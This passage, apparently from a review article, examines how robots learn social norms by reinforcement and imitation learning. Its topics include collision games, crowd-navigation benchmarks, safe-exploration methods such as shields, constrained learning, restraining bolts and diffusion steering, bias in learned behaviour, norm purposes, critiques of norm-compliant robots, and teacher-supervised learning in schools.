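They then trained two software agents by reinforcement learning. Both started with a network that had learned from human games and practised with a mix of other programs. One agent's reward depended on the task, mainly its own score, its progress and its predicted risk of a collision. The other agent's reward also rose with the players' combined score and fell for unpredictable games and for angles that didn't add up to 90°.

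With the task reward alone, the average collision probability stayed at about 0.15, and the two angles added up to 75°, which means both players tended to push ahead. With the norm terms, the collision probability fell to about 0.05, and the angles added up to about 90°.

The scoring helps to explain the first agent's behaviour. Leaving aside the cost of changing speed, a pedestrian who gives way safely keeps 50 points. One who pushes ahead gets 100 with probability 1 − *p* and −150 with probability *p*, so pushing ahead pays as long as

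100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* > 50, or *p* < 0.2

For the vehicle, the limit is 0.25. A selfish player should therefore accept a considerable risk of a crash in order to go first.

Yet the agent with the norm terms also earned the highest score for itself in a tournament of ten programs. So a better policy existed even by the selfish measure, but the agent without those terms did not find it in 256,000 steps. It might have with longer training or more varied exploration. The agent with the norm terms also had twice the penalty for a predicted collision, which may explain some of its extra caution. The published reward has no separate term for advantage awareness.

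Neither of these agents played against people. Yang and colleagues instead tested people against small networks that copied the decisions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four prompts. Twenty-four new participants played 72 games each. The researchers told them that the pairing worked as in the first experiment, where players mostly faced one another, but in fact every opponent was one of these networks. When the prompt included the three principles, the combined score was nearly four times as high as with a plain description of the game, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. It was only 12% higher than with a prompt that simply put avoiding collisions first. The players also risked only points, and people may behave differently in front of a moving vehicle.

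Two further results matter for robots that learn from examples or meet identical robots. A network trained only on the most successful human games did worse than one trained on all of them, probably because it had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. A program playing against a copy of itself scored lower without advantage awareness. Two identical robots at a doorway would likewise have to use some difference in their positions or speeds to determine which goes first.

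### From simulated crowds to real ones

*Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) compared three conventional planners with six learned ones in simulation. Although the conventional planners received the full map and everyone's exact position, the learned planners were safer at doorways and reached their goals more often at intersections. In corridors, the two kinds performed about equally well. In open spaces with random movement, the conventional planners were faster but had more collisions. The best learned planner overall predicted where people would go.

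The benchmark measured success, speed, path length and distance from people, so a robot could do well on it while keeping to the side that people in the building don't use. One of the two models that controlled the benchmark's crowds was ORCA, which produced left and right passes about equally often in Chen and colleagues' tests. If the benchmark's simulated people behaved the same way, they couldn't have taught the robot which side to keep to.

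In some current tests, the simulated people don't respond to the robot. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a popular benchmark in which 20 people avoid one another but ignore the robot. This stops the robot from learning to push through and expect people to move. The original benchmark also lets the robot leave the 12-by-12-metre area, which may have inflated earlier results. The crowd in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* (2026) doesn't react to the robot either. A robot can learn to avoid such people, but it can't learn how two parties settle on which side to pass, because only the robot adjusts to the other.

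*NavIsaacLab* (2026) reports that a policy trained entirely in simulation drove a robot through a busy corridor and a crowded lobby without further tuning. Such demonstrations show that transfer to physical robots is possible, but not how often it fails. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025), a survey of more than 100 systems, found that only about half had been run on a physical robot, and that those had severe difficulty matching their simulated results. The reasons include sensor noise, people hidden from view and behaviour that the simulated crowds lacked. The field also has no standard measure of social behaviour, so gains are hard to compare across studies.

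Some researchers ask people how comfortable they find a robot's movements. *RLSLM* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) built a measure of discomfort from earlier psychological experiments into the reward of a simulated agent. In this measure, discomfort falls with the square of the distance and is greater in front of a person than behind. Thirty people then watched the agent walk past them in virtual reality and gave it an average comfort rating of 4.21 out of 5, 1.12 points above the better of two rule-based methods. But the participants stood still and the agent followed paths computed in advance, so the test didn't cover encounters where both were moving.

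Another approach is to train on recordings of real streets. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) describes a policy trained on videos that people filmed while walking, then tested on a physical robot and in cities that weren't in the training data. Such videos show which side people take when they pass each other. However, the recorded pedestrians can't react to the robot, so the researchers also ran tests with pedestrians controlled by two different models. They checked the simulator by replaying the path of the person who had held the camera. It counted a collision in 28% of the episodes, mostly with other pedestrians, although few of the people filming can have bumped into anyone. The estimated positions may be slightly off, or people may pass one another more closely than the simulator allows. A robot trained to avoid every such collision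 would then keep a greater distance than people do, and might be unable to pass them in a narrow corridor.

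## Harm during exploration and limits on what a robot may try

When a robot has to break a rule to discover it, the people around it bear the consequences. If a care robot crosses the rug to test whether anyone minds, it may block the residents' view of the television, startle someone into dropping a cup, or trip someone. Learning by watching prevents only some of these harms. The robot makes most of its mistakes around the first residents it meets, and later residents benefit from what it has learned.

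### Mistakes a robot can repair and harms it must never risk

A robot that breaks a minor norm, such as by passing someone on the wrong side or crossing in front of the television, can move away, apologise and do it differently next time. But it can't undo knocking over a frail resident, filming someone in the bathroom or blocking a nurse's way in an emergency. Designers have to rule out harms like these before the learning starts, however much a trial would teach the robot. The limits also depend on the person, since a fast approach that annoys one resident could make another fall.

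Trial and error works badly for rare harms. Suppose that one unexpected approach in 10,000 makes someone fall. The Osaka greeting experiment included roughly 2,700 random handshake offers, and the same number of unexpected approaches would have a 24% chance of causing at least one fall. If nobody fell, the trials would show only with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 900, which is still far too high for a robot that approaches people all day.

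Combining every harm into a single reward is also risky, because the robot can then trade one harm against another. In *DR-MPC*, Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained a robot near people with a penalty of 15 for a collision and 5.6 for each metre per second of change in a person's speed. Making someone slow down by half a metre per second therefore carried a penalty of 2.8. If these were the only two terms, the robot would do better to accept a collision probability of up to about 19% than to slow someone down by that much.

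In one simulation, the aim of not disturbing people's movements conflicted with the aim of keeping a safe distance from them. The robot came dangerously close to someone in 31% of episodes when it was penalized for disturbing people's movements, and in 21% when it was not, although it took longer to cover the same distance without the penalty. Engineers therefore also restrict which actions a robot may try, or where it may try them.

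### Training in simulation first

The strictest limit is to allow no trials near people until the robot has finished learning. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues took this approach in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), with a robot controller that steers by laser scans. The controller spent about 20 hours learning to detect simulated people, 10 minutes imitating an existing planner and 7 hours on reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained it further in simulation for the sensors of two physical robots before putting it on either one.

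The simulated people couldn't see the robot during training. In one set of simulated tests where they could see it, the robot reached its goal in 94.2% of episodes and hit nobody. For the physical robots, the researchers report how fast the software ran but give no success or collision rates.

Training in simulation ensures that nobody gets hurt during training, but the robot may still cause harm afterwards if the simulated people don't behave like real ones. The robot also can't learn in simulation any norm that the simulation leaves out. If the designers already know the residents' rules about the rug well enough to simulate them, the robot has little need to discover them.

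### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield lets the robot learn among people but checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate a shield automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "never enter the bathroom" or "wait until the door is open". The shield works with any learning algorithm because it depends only on the learner's inputs and outputs. In most of the published tests, it also improved learning.

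If the rules and the model of the surroundings are correct, the robot never breaks the rules, even on its first day. That assumption is demanding, because the shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, and it has to look ahead. For example, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs a metre to stop, so a shield that acted only when the robot was about to touch someone would act too late.

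Van Der Meer and colleagues tested a similar filter, which scales back the available speeds and turns so that the robot's next position doesn't overlap anything in the latest laser scan. The table compares simulation results for a simple learned policy without the filter and a version with it. The filtered version also chose speeds by another method, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

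| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Hit an obstacle | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| Hit a person | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Share of the path more than 0.5 m from everyone | 87.6% | 85.0% |

The version with the collision filter hit far fewer obstacles, but it ran out of time more often and was no better at keeping its distance from people.

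A shield also stops the robot from finding out that a rule is wrong or has exceptions. If the shield keeps it out of every bedroom, the robot can't discover that one resident would like her tea brought to her bed. Someone has to tell the designers, who then change the rule. That limitation seems acceptable for bedrooms and bathrooms, but a shield that covered every possible annoyance would leave the robot following a script again.

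### Limiting average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning allows some breaches but limits how many. In its standard form, the robot looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d

Here r(t) is the reward at step *t*, and c(t) is a separate measure of harm, such as 1 for each complaint. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, E is the average over many runs, and *d* is the most harm the designers will accept.

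A common way to solve this is to reward the robot with r − λc and adjust λ, the penalty for each complaint, during training. The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it. Suppose that each trip past the television earns 1 for speed and causes one complaint, while the route behind the chairs earns 0.5 and causes none. If λ starts at 0, the robot takes the television route until λ passes 0.5 and the other route earns more. The residents may therefore have to complain many times before the robot meets the limit.

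A robot following the best policy under this limit would also go on annoying people as often as the limit allows. If the designers accept 0.1 complaints per trip, the best policy is to cross in front of the television on every tenth trip, because that raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.55.

A limit on the average number of complaints also allows many in a single evening. Ten complaints in one evening and none in the next ninety-nine give the same average as one complaint every ten evenings. This is tolerable when the robot blocks the television, but not when it makes someone fall. Setting the limit *d* to zero doesn't solve the problem if the robot has to cause harm before it knows which actions are harmful.

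Designers may not know all the constraints a robot should follow. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) describes a system that infers constraints as it learns, by combining its own exploration with imitation of an expert. The system adds each constraint to the reward as a penalty and can later form exceptions to it, so a mistaken constraint need not be permanent.

### Penalties for breaking norms

Penalties alone restrict the robot even less, because it can still do anything if it accepts the loss of reward. It is also hard to choose penalties that produce the intended behaviour. One line of work uses "restraining bolts", named after the devices in Star Wars that force droids to obey. In the original version, from *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority writes rules in temporal logic about features of the world that the learner might not use.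 The learner receives extra reward for satisfying the rules.

Rewarding compliance can backfire when a norm applies only in certain situations. A robot that earned a point for every minute in which it didn't block the television could collect points by staying in another room. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) therefore penalised violations instead, but they still had to find the right penalties by trial and error.

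The same researchers removed that guesswork in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, presented in 2025 at IJCAI, a major AI conference. In their Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts, the designers rank the norms and a program calculates the penalties. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a separate value estimate for each aim. The agent rates an action *a* by

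Q(a) − w₁V₁(a) − w₂V₂(a) − …

where Q(a) is the reward it expects from its task, V₁(a) is the discounted number of times it expects to break the first norm, and w₁ is the penalty for that norm.

To set the penalties, the program first finds every policy that would be best under some combination of them. It keeps the policies that break the top-ranked norm least, then narrows these to the ones that break the second norm least, and so on. It then calculates the smallest penalties that make one of the remaining policies best overall.

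Neufeld and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid areas with bandits. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, because every route to the market led through a dangerous area. With both norms, ranked in that order, it crossed that area but avoided another one, even though crossing it would have yielded more goods.

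The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the norm against entering a dangerous area ranked lower. This can happen because the penalties also depend on how often and how soon the agent would break each norm, and what it would gain. A designer who simply gave more important norms larger penalties might not get the intended ranking.

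The method can also handle duties that arise once a norm has been broken. In a second test, the merchant had to give up its goods if it entered a dangerous area and bandits attacked. It gave them up when it had to cross the first dangerous area, and it still avoided the next one. A care robot could use the same structure for a rule that it shouldn't block the television, but should cross quickly and apologise if it has to.

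Building norms into the learning process usually means retraining from scratch whenever the norms change, as Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues point out. The ordered version can switch a norm off and on again because it keeps separate estimates for each norm. In one test, a norm forbade cutting wood, with a penalty of 88.1, but after 15 steps an exception allowed a merchant without wood to take some. The exception added a bonus of 88.1 to cancel the penalty. The merchant left the first tree alone and cut wood at the second.

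The guarantee covers only the policy of an agent that has learned perfectly, which breaks the norms as little as their ranking allows. The merchant can still walk into dangerous areas and collect penalties while it is learning. Someone also has to write and rank the norms, and a program has to detect every violation.

The calculation also takes a lot of time and memory. For the first test, it ran for about two and a half hours on one processor core and used up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the world was tiny. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is about 10⁶⁰ for 4 actions and 100 states.

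### Teaching the rules of a shop

A robot learns little from penalties about what to do instead, and if it receives a reward only at the end of a long task, it may never find the right sequence of actions. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, used norms to guide the search. They borrowed the idea of an institution from economics and social science, and represented an institution as a set of roles, actions, objects and norms. In their "Store" institution, a buyer must take the right goods and then pay at the right place.

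A separate table, called a grounding, linked these general terms to a particular setting, in which the buyer was a simulated robot named Robby and the goods were a pack of batteries. A program then checked Robby's behaviour so far and classified each norm as fulfilled, violated or neither.

When Robby received a reward only for fulfilling all the norms, it learned to buy the batteries in a shop with three items. In a shop with 13, it succeeded in only one of ten training runs. The researchers then used the grounding to remove details of irrelevant items, which cut the robot's input from 162 numbers to 39. With the smaller input, almost all the runs succeeded.

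In a harder version, Robby also had to leave through the door after paying. There were now five norms, and Robby earned a reward of 0.2 for fulfilling each one. If these rewards were simply added up, Robby could have learned to break one norm and still collect the rewards for the others. Tomic and colleagues therefore tried either stopping the rewards after a violation or restarting the episode, and restarting worked slightly better.

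The learned behaviour also transferred. After the researchers changed "goods" from batteries to a drill, Robby bought the drill without retraining. They then gave the same policy to a simulated forklift, with a box as the goods and a disposal hatch as the place to pay. In most episodes, the forklift found the box and took it to the hatch. Forklifts trained from scratch made no significant progress in four million steps.

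Robby learned in a game engine, where it could repeatedly walk out without paying. A real shop can't be restarted after a theft, so the method makes sense mainly as training before a robot meets people. Robby learned only the norms in the specification. As Tomic and colleagues note, customers also have to avoid bumping into others or making too much noise, and the Store contains no such norms.

### Exploring within a fixed policy

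A robot trained in simulation can keep learning after deployment, for instance to pick up the local convention, but it then risks losing skills it already has. To try to avoid this, the robot in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) adapts by choosing only among actions that an existing navigation policy produces.

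The existing policy is a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random numbers, or noise, and refines them step by step into an action. In the same situation, different noise can lead to different actions, such as passing a pedestrian on the left or on the right. The researchers froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one to choose the noise.

Ordinary exploration usually adds random variation to one preferred action. If a robot that prefers to pass a pedestrian on the left gradually shifts to the right, it heads straight for the pedestrian halfway through the shift. Choosing different noise for a frozen policy lets the robot switch directly from one side to the other, provided that the policy produces both options.

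To give the diffusion policy a range of actions, Nagahisa and colleagues first trained three other policies in a simulated crowd of 30 people. They collected 5,000 episodes from each and trained the diffusion policy to imitate the successful episodes. The robot then had to cross a corridor with five simulated pedestrians. Depending on the run, it had to keep left, keep right or stay inside a marked area, and it received a penalty of 0.25 each time it broke the rule. A fourth scene had no such rule but a crowd of 15.

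They compared diffusion steering with three other ways to continue training. The published curves show how each robot's success rate (how often it reached its goal without a collision) changed from the original policy's over 5,000 episodes.

| Method | What it learns | Success rate during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion steering | Which noise to give the frozen policy | A slight early drop in the crowd of 15, otherwise almost unchanged |
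| Policy Decorator | A correction to each action, limited in size and introduced gradually | Almost unchanged under keep-right, with a late drop under keep-left |
| Residual learning | A correction without these limits | Large drops, some temporary and some lasting |
| Direct fine-tuning (DPPO) | Changes to the diffusion policy itself | Large drops, some temporary and some lasting |

With steering, the robot also followed each of the rules, which the original policy had ignored. Residual learning's wider exploration led to a slightly higher total reward in the end, but also to more failures along the way. In a building, some of those failures would be collisions with people.

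The researchers then trained a physical robot for 500 episodes in a space of 6 by 9 metres. The five pedestrians were still simulated, so nobody could get hurt or react unexpectedly. Steering again kept the success rate fairly steady, while Policy Decorator's fell substantially under the keep-left rule. But Policy Decorator earned more total reward. Nagahisa and colleagues suggest that the physical robot's lower top speed, 0.5 instead of 1 metre per second, left the frozen policy with fewer different actions.

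The researchers wrote the rule into the reward, and the program detected every violation, so neither test shows that a robot can discover a convention from people. They also defined left and right as seen from above, so the correct side of the corridor was the same whichever way the robot was heading, whereas people who keep left switch sides on their way back.

Steering confines the search to behaviour that mostly worked before, but it offers no formal guarantee of safety either. The frozen policy can collide with people, and the learner could pick noise that leads to a collision.

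### Learning near real people

Two other teams let robots learn while real people walked around them. Both started from a controller that already worked, because random movements would have been dangerous.

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *SELFI*, began with a camera-guided policy trained to stay out of people's way. It came with a mathematical estimate, J, of how good a planned path is, based on a 3D model of the surroundings and predictions of where people will walk. During live training, the robot added a learned correction C to that estimate:

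value of an action = J + C

The correction starts near zero, so at first the robot behaves much as before. The correction then grows wherever experience shows that the estimate was wrong. After about two hours of live training, the robot moved out of pedestrians' way earlier and avoided small or transparent objects it had previously overlooked. Participants in a user study also judged its behaviour more socially compliant.

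The estimate guides this robot's exploration but does not limit it. If J is 1 point higher for a wide detour than for a close pass, the robot will choose the close pass once the correction for the close pass is more than 1 point higher than for the detour. The robot can therefore learn behaviour that the original policy never showed, including behaviour that people dislike.

Han and colleagues' robot learned to avoid people without any training in simulation. It began with a controller that followed a path and ignored people. A learned part suggested movements to avoid them, and the robot blended the two:

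action = α × avoiding movement + (1 − α) × path-following movement

At first α was small, so the robot mostly followed the path. The robot also had a safety check for situations unlike those in its memory. In these, it predicted the next two seconds by assuming that everyone would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. If its chosen action would bring it too close to someone, it took a safer one.

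The robot learned from 3.75 hours of data, which took about 15 hours to collect because of pauses for updates and charging. Up to four people were around it at a time. The researchers then compared it with three other robots over six test loops each. A warning means a robot came so close that a collision was likely.

| | Steps to the goal | Warnings near people, per loop | Warnings at the edge of the path, per loop |
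|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules only, no learning | 158 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Trained in simulation | 175 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Trained in a more realistic simulation | 161 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Trained near people | 146 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The robot that had learned near people was fastest and never got too close to the edge. Its advantage in avoiding people is less certain because the counts are small. It had two warnings in six loops (0.3 per loop), compared with three or four for the robots trained in simulation.

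During live training, the robot's performance got worse before it improved. A separate simulation showed how the safety check affected this pattern. The check prevented many early mistakes, but it intervened less often as more situations became familiar. The robot was then free to explore and made some of its mistakes at this later stage, and the number of warnings rose for a while. In the end, it performed about as well as a robot trained without the check.

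The people around the real robot were familiar with it, and nobody stopped to stare or deliberately blocked its way. Care-home residents would be less prepared for the robot's mistakes, and their behavior would be harder for it to handle. It might be safer to keep the check active near people even in familiar situations, although the robot would then learn more slowly.

### Behaviour the robot never tries

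Every restriction that keeps a robot's trials safe also removes some of the evidence it could learn from. With diffusion steering, for example, if no noise makes the frozen policy pass on the left, the robot can't discover that people expect it to, no matter how long it trains or how clearly they complain.

If the policy only rarely makes the robot pass on the left, the robot may still find the behaviour and then repeat it. Suppose a random choice of noise produces a left pass once in 1,000 tries and the robot gets one try per episode. Over 500 episodes, it has a 39% chance of passing on the left at least once. More episodes raise that chance only if the probability of a left pass on each try is above zero.

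According to *SIME* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), robots that improve through practice tend to repeat what they can already do, even without limits on what they may try, and so fail to produce useful new data. The paper's method makes the robot try distinctly different ways of doing a task and then learn only from the most valuable attempts. If the robot practises near people, the attempts it discards would still disturb them.

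Nagahisa and colleagues' results suggest that a more varied starting policy helps. When they built the diffusion policy from three trained policies instead of one, the robot earned more reward in every scene, and the results varied less between runs. Imitating three more conventional policies worked slightly better in the crowd of 15 but much worse under the keep-left and keep-right rules, probably because those policies offered less choice.

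The robot imitated only episodes in which it had reached its goal without a collision. Selecting episodes this way favours safe routes on either side of a pedestrian, but it gives the robot no reason to hold a door, join a queue or wait while someone with a walking frame decides where to go. If the residents expect any of these behaviours, the designers have to add them, for instance by demonstrating them and testing them in an empty corridor. The robot can then learn from the residents when to use them.

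## Learning the wrong norm, and how people supervise and correct it

A robot can learn from people without hurting anyone and still learn something it shouldn't. It may copy a habit that is common but unfair, or obey a rule in a situation nobody anticipated. Such mistakes can last for months because they seldom cause accidents that prompt an investigation.

### Common behaviour that is unfair or unlawful

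Many robots learn to move among people by imitating them. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, warn that these robots can also learn people's discrimination. Their main example is an earlier navigation system that gave each person a near or far comfort zone, based partly on gender. Its rules never allowed the near zone for a woman. The system adjusted the zones using people's emotional reactions, but only the part that depended on how well the robot knew someone, so the robot would keep its distance from a woman however warmly she reacted. A guide robot with this system might lose contact with the women it was guiding.

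Treating people differently can be fair. Hurtado and colleagues accept a robot that moves more slowly around older adults, but not one that changes its speed according to race.

One proposed remedy is to let the robot relearn after deployment. The robot records its encounters, including distances, speeds and collisions, and a program sorts similar encounters into clusters. If a cluster is closely related to a protected characteristic such as gender, age or disability, the robot loses reward for that behaviour and retrains.

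Suppose a care robot has 1,000 encounters with people, 300 of them with people who use walking frames. It cuts in front of the person in 45 of those 300 encounters (15%) and in 15 of the other 700 (about 2%). The program would detect the difference, but not whether the robot misjudges slow walkers or just overtakes them more often. If the penalty depended only on the difference between the two rates, the robot could also avoid it by cutting in front of everyone equally often.

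Small groups are harder to protect. If the robot cuts in front of the only wheelchair user on 20% of passes, there is a 38% chance that it does so at most once in ten passes, an observed rate of 10% or less. The robot may also not know who belongs to which group. Hurtado and colleagues suggest that unusually distinct clusters could still trigger an alarm for people to investigate. They illustrate their framework with imagined cases, such as a cleaning robot in a shopping mall.

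Many common driving habits are illegal. Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD 12 learned from millions of examples of human driving. According to Sumability's *Tesla's AI Drives Itself With Neural Network*, a summary of Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, human drivers often don't strictly follow the rules, and the system copied this behavior. The account is second-hand and includes no measurements.

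More recent tests have measured unlawful driving but not its cause. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* describes tests by a Belgian mobility organisation, in which Tesla's system broke the limit in 55% of cases in 30 km/h zones. But in 90% of those zones the car's screen showed a limit of 50 km/h, so the system may have had the wrong limit rather than copied impatient drivers. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, which could result from imitating drivers from other countries or from a missing rule. In the United States, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) covers alleged traffic violations by the same system and whether it correctly detects signals, signs and lane markings.

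Developers could remove unlawful examples from the training data, but they might also lose useful ones, as apparently happened when Yang and colleagues' network learned only from the most successful games. They could also fix some rules in advance, for instance with a shield. Olson argues for such "moral guard rails" because a system that learns norms only from people will behave ethically only if people happen to teach it good norms. Guard rails work only for rules the designers know about, and the rule on overtaking cyclists, for example, differs from country to country.

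### The letter and the spirit of a norm

Suppose the residents of a care home walk round a rug to avoid waking another resident, who is asleep in the chair beside it. A robot learns to go round the rug too, but it defeats the purpose of the rule by playing its delivery chime on the way and waking her.

Watching the residents for longer would probably not help. "Keep off the rug while she sleeps" and "don't wake her" almost always predict the same route. If a resident is 95% likely to walk round the rug under either rule, seeing a thousand such detours would not change the odds between the two rules. The robot could tell them apart only on an unusual occasion, such as when someone runs across the rug because the sleeping woman has started to choke.

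Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that purely data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning are inadequate for this problem. A rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, so they propose combining learning from data with common-sense inference. For example, a robot that knew that noise wakes people could work out why the residents take the detour, and switch off its chime.

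A robot that infers a rule's purpose may get it wrong. If it decided that the detour protects the carpet, it might clean its wheels and drive straight across. It might also drop silly rules, because they have no practical purpose.

People could supervise a robot more easily if they could see which rules it was using. *NormAct*'s planners often failed to apply norms that they apparently knew, and a record of the active norms would make such failures easier to find. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, even when two norms conflict. An agent that has only learned which actions to choose can't represent such a conflict.

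Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose one explicit format. They write a norm as

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f states how strongly people demand or forbid the action, from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest duty, and P is how widely people comply. Speed can count as a norm too, for instance with a strength of 0.3. If announcing itself before it enters a patient's room has a strength of 0.7, the robot should take the extra few seconds to do so.

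With this format, a robot can weigh norms against one another and learn exceptions. For example, a robot that has learned to be quiet in a patient's room can add that it should answer when the patient asks a question. But none of the five parts records why the community has the norm, so the robot that woke the sleeping woman could explain which norm it followed, but not that it had misunderstood the norm's purpose.

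### Objections to norm-compliant robots

A robot may also understand a norm perfectly, but the norm may be bad. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, criticise the assumption that following norms leads to good behaviour. Most of their objections also apply to scripted robots, since a designer has to choose norms when writing a script.

Several of the objections concern who makes that choice. If experts choose, the robot may impose their idea of what is good for people, for example by ignoring any command that contains a swear word. If users vote, 51% of them can impose a norm on the other 49%. The people consulted may also overlook norms they don't share. Coggins and Steinert imagine a receptionist robot in western Europe that offends some Muslim women by politely asking visitors to uncover their faces. They recommend involving marginalised groups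 in the design. In some cases the robot could do without a common rule, for example by speaking formally to one resident and casually to another. Other cases need a single rule for everyone, such as which side of a corridor the robot keeps to.

Another objection is that people may follow a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each thinks the others support it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. In one study, many students who disliked heavy drinking believed they were unusual and drank to fit in. A robot that learned from watching them would describe the norm correctly, but following it would add to the false impression that everyone approves.

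Coggins and Steinert suggest holding group discussions in which people say whether they really endorse a norm. But people who hide their opinion from their neighbours may also hide it in a discussion with them. An anonymous questionnaire might work better. The residents would need to see the results, because a robot that dropped the norm without explanation might seem rude.

Communities also abandon norms, sometimes within weeks, as many Europeans did with handshakes at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A robot that updates too slowly keeps following an outdated norm, but one that updates too quickly mistakes a few violations for a change. Suppose it drops a norm whenever at least three of the last ten people broke it. If 5% of people normally break each norm, the robot would wrongly drop a given norm in about 1% of checks, so a robot with 100 norms would wrongly drop about one at each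 check. If 40% of people had stopped following a norm, the robot would still miss the change 17% of the time.

People's reactions can help a robot decide whether a norm still holds. If they still frown at those who break it, it probably does, and if they stop frowning, it may be fading. Coggins and Steinert recommend updating a robot's norms continuously, but add that technical measures alone can't solve many of these problems. A company may sincerely support equality and still choose a male voice for a robot that gives orders, because staff are used to taking orders from men. A female voice might annoy people who don't realise they still follow the old norm.

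Robots may also change the norms people follow. Patients with a robot nurse would have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and human nurses would have to keep reminding them. Coggins and Steinert also cite a 2019 survey in which more than half of voice assistant users said they were rude to the assistants. The survey doesn't show that these users became ruder to other people, but some researchers have reported that regular users start to give more orders in conversation.

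### Whose reactions the robot learns from

A robot that learns from people's reactions learns mostly from those who come near it, and they may not be typical. In *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction*, Fraune, Šabanović and Kanda (2019) watched 2,714 people pass a robot called Robovie in a mall in Osaka. Robovie turned to anyone who came close and offered directions. A researcher typed in their destinations because the mall was too noisy for speech recognition.

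About 15% of the people who passed Robovie came close enough for it to start talking to them. The rate was 4% for people alone and 38% for people in mixed-age groups, such as families. People alone made up 57% of those who passed, but the published rates imply that they made up only about 16% of those who came that close. If Robovie had learned social norms from these encounters, it would have learned mainly what suits groups.

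People were much more likely to engage with the robot if someone in their own group had just done so. Seeing strangers with the robot didn't have this effect. Fraune and colleagues interpret the result as people following a group norm, but the study was observational, and families may have had more time to explore than people on business. The measure also exaggerates the effect because it counted anyone who came close, even a father who followed his daughter to the robot but had no interest in it.

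The reactions of people in a group are not independent evidence, just as residents' detours are not independent when they follow a nurse round a rug in single file. A few persistent people can therefore decide what the robot learns, much as a committed minority can overturn a convention. Designers could count each group once, but they would still have no feedback from people who walked past.

Malle and colleagues would instead ask the community repeatedly, beginning by collecting norms for each setting. In one test, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant and typed what people are supposed to do there or what they aren't allowed to do. Of the most frequently named duties, 87.5% belonged to only one setting, compared with 46% of the prohibitions. In a second test, 100 people recognised duties faster and more reliably than prohibitions. People instructing a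 robot may therefore forget to mention many prohibitions, which are also hard to learn by watching.

The proposed remedy is a Norm Learning Game, first in text and later in virtual reality. A teacher might tell the robot that it is at the front desk and has to take medication to a patient's room. The robot proposes a plan, and the teacher can correct it by pointing out that the robot has misunderstood the situation, adding a missing norm or changing how important a norm is. In the game, the robot can propose something offensive without offending anyone. Comparing many teachers' answers also helps it distinguish shared norms from personal taste and lets it ask about contradictions. The process continues after the robot starts work.

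Malle and colleagues had not tested the proposal as a whole when they published it. Repeated feedback would correct some mistakes but not a bias in who gives it, since the residents with the most time or the strongest opinions may play most often. Averaging the answers could also harm a minority. If 44 of 45 residents don't mind the robot passing close by, the average will barely reflect the answer of the one who does mind because she loses her balance easily.

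### A teacher who can veto the robot

A supervisor can catch some of a robot's mistakes before they affect anyone. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested this approach with their SPARC method in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019). The robot starts with no behaviour of its own, and a teacher selects its actions on a tablet. The robot learns from these choices and soon begins to suggest actions, which the teacher can approve, cancel or replace. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out its suggestion after a short delay.

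The study took place in two primary schools in Plymouth, with 75 children aged 8 to 10. Each child played a touchscreen game about what animals eat and had to keep ten animals alive by feeding them. A small humanoid robot could give hints, such as moving an animal towards its food, or say something encouraging. It had 655 possible actions and chose among them using 210 measurements of the game and the child's behaviour. The robot's teacher was a psychology PhD student who didn't know how the learning worked or what the researchers expected to find.

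Each child played four rounds and took tests before, between and after them. The learning gain is the share of the possible improvement that a child achieved.

| Group (25 children each) | Robot during the game | Average learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Gave only the initial instructions | 0.12 |
| Supervised | Learned under the teacher's control | 0.11 |
| Autonomous | Used what it had learned, without supervision | 0.14 |

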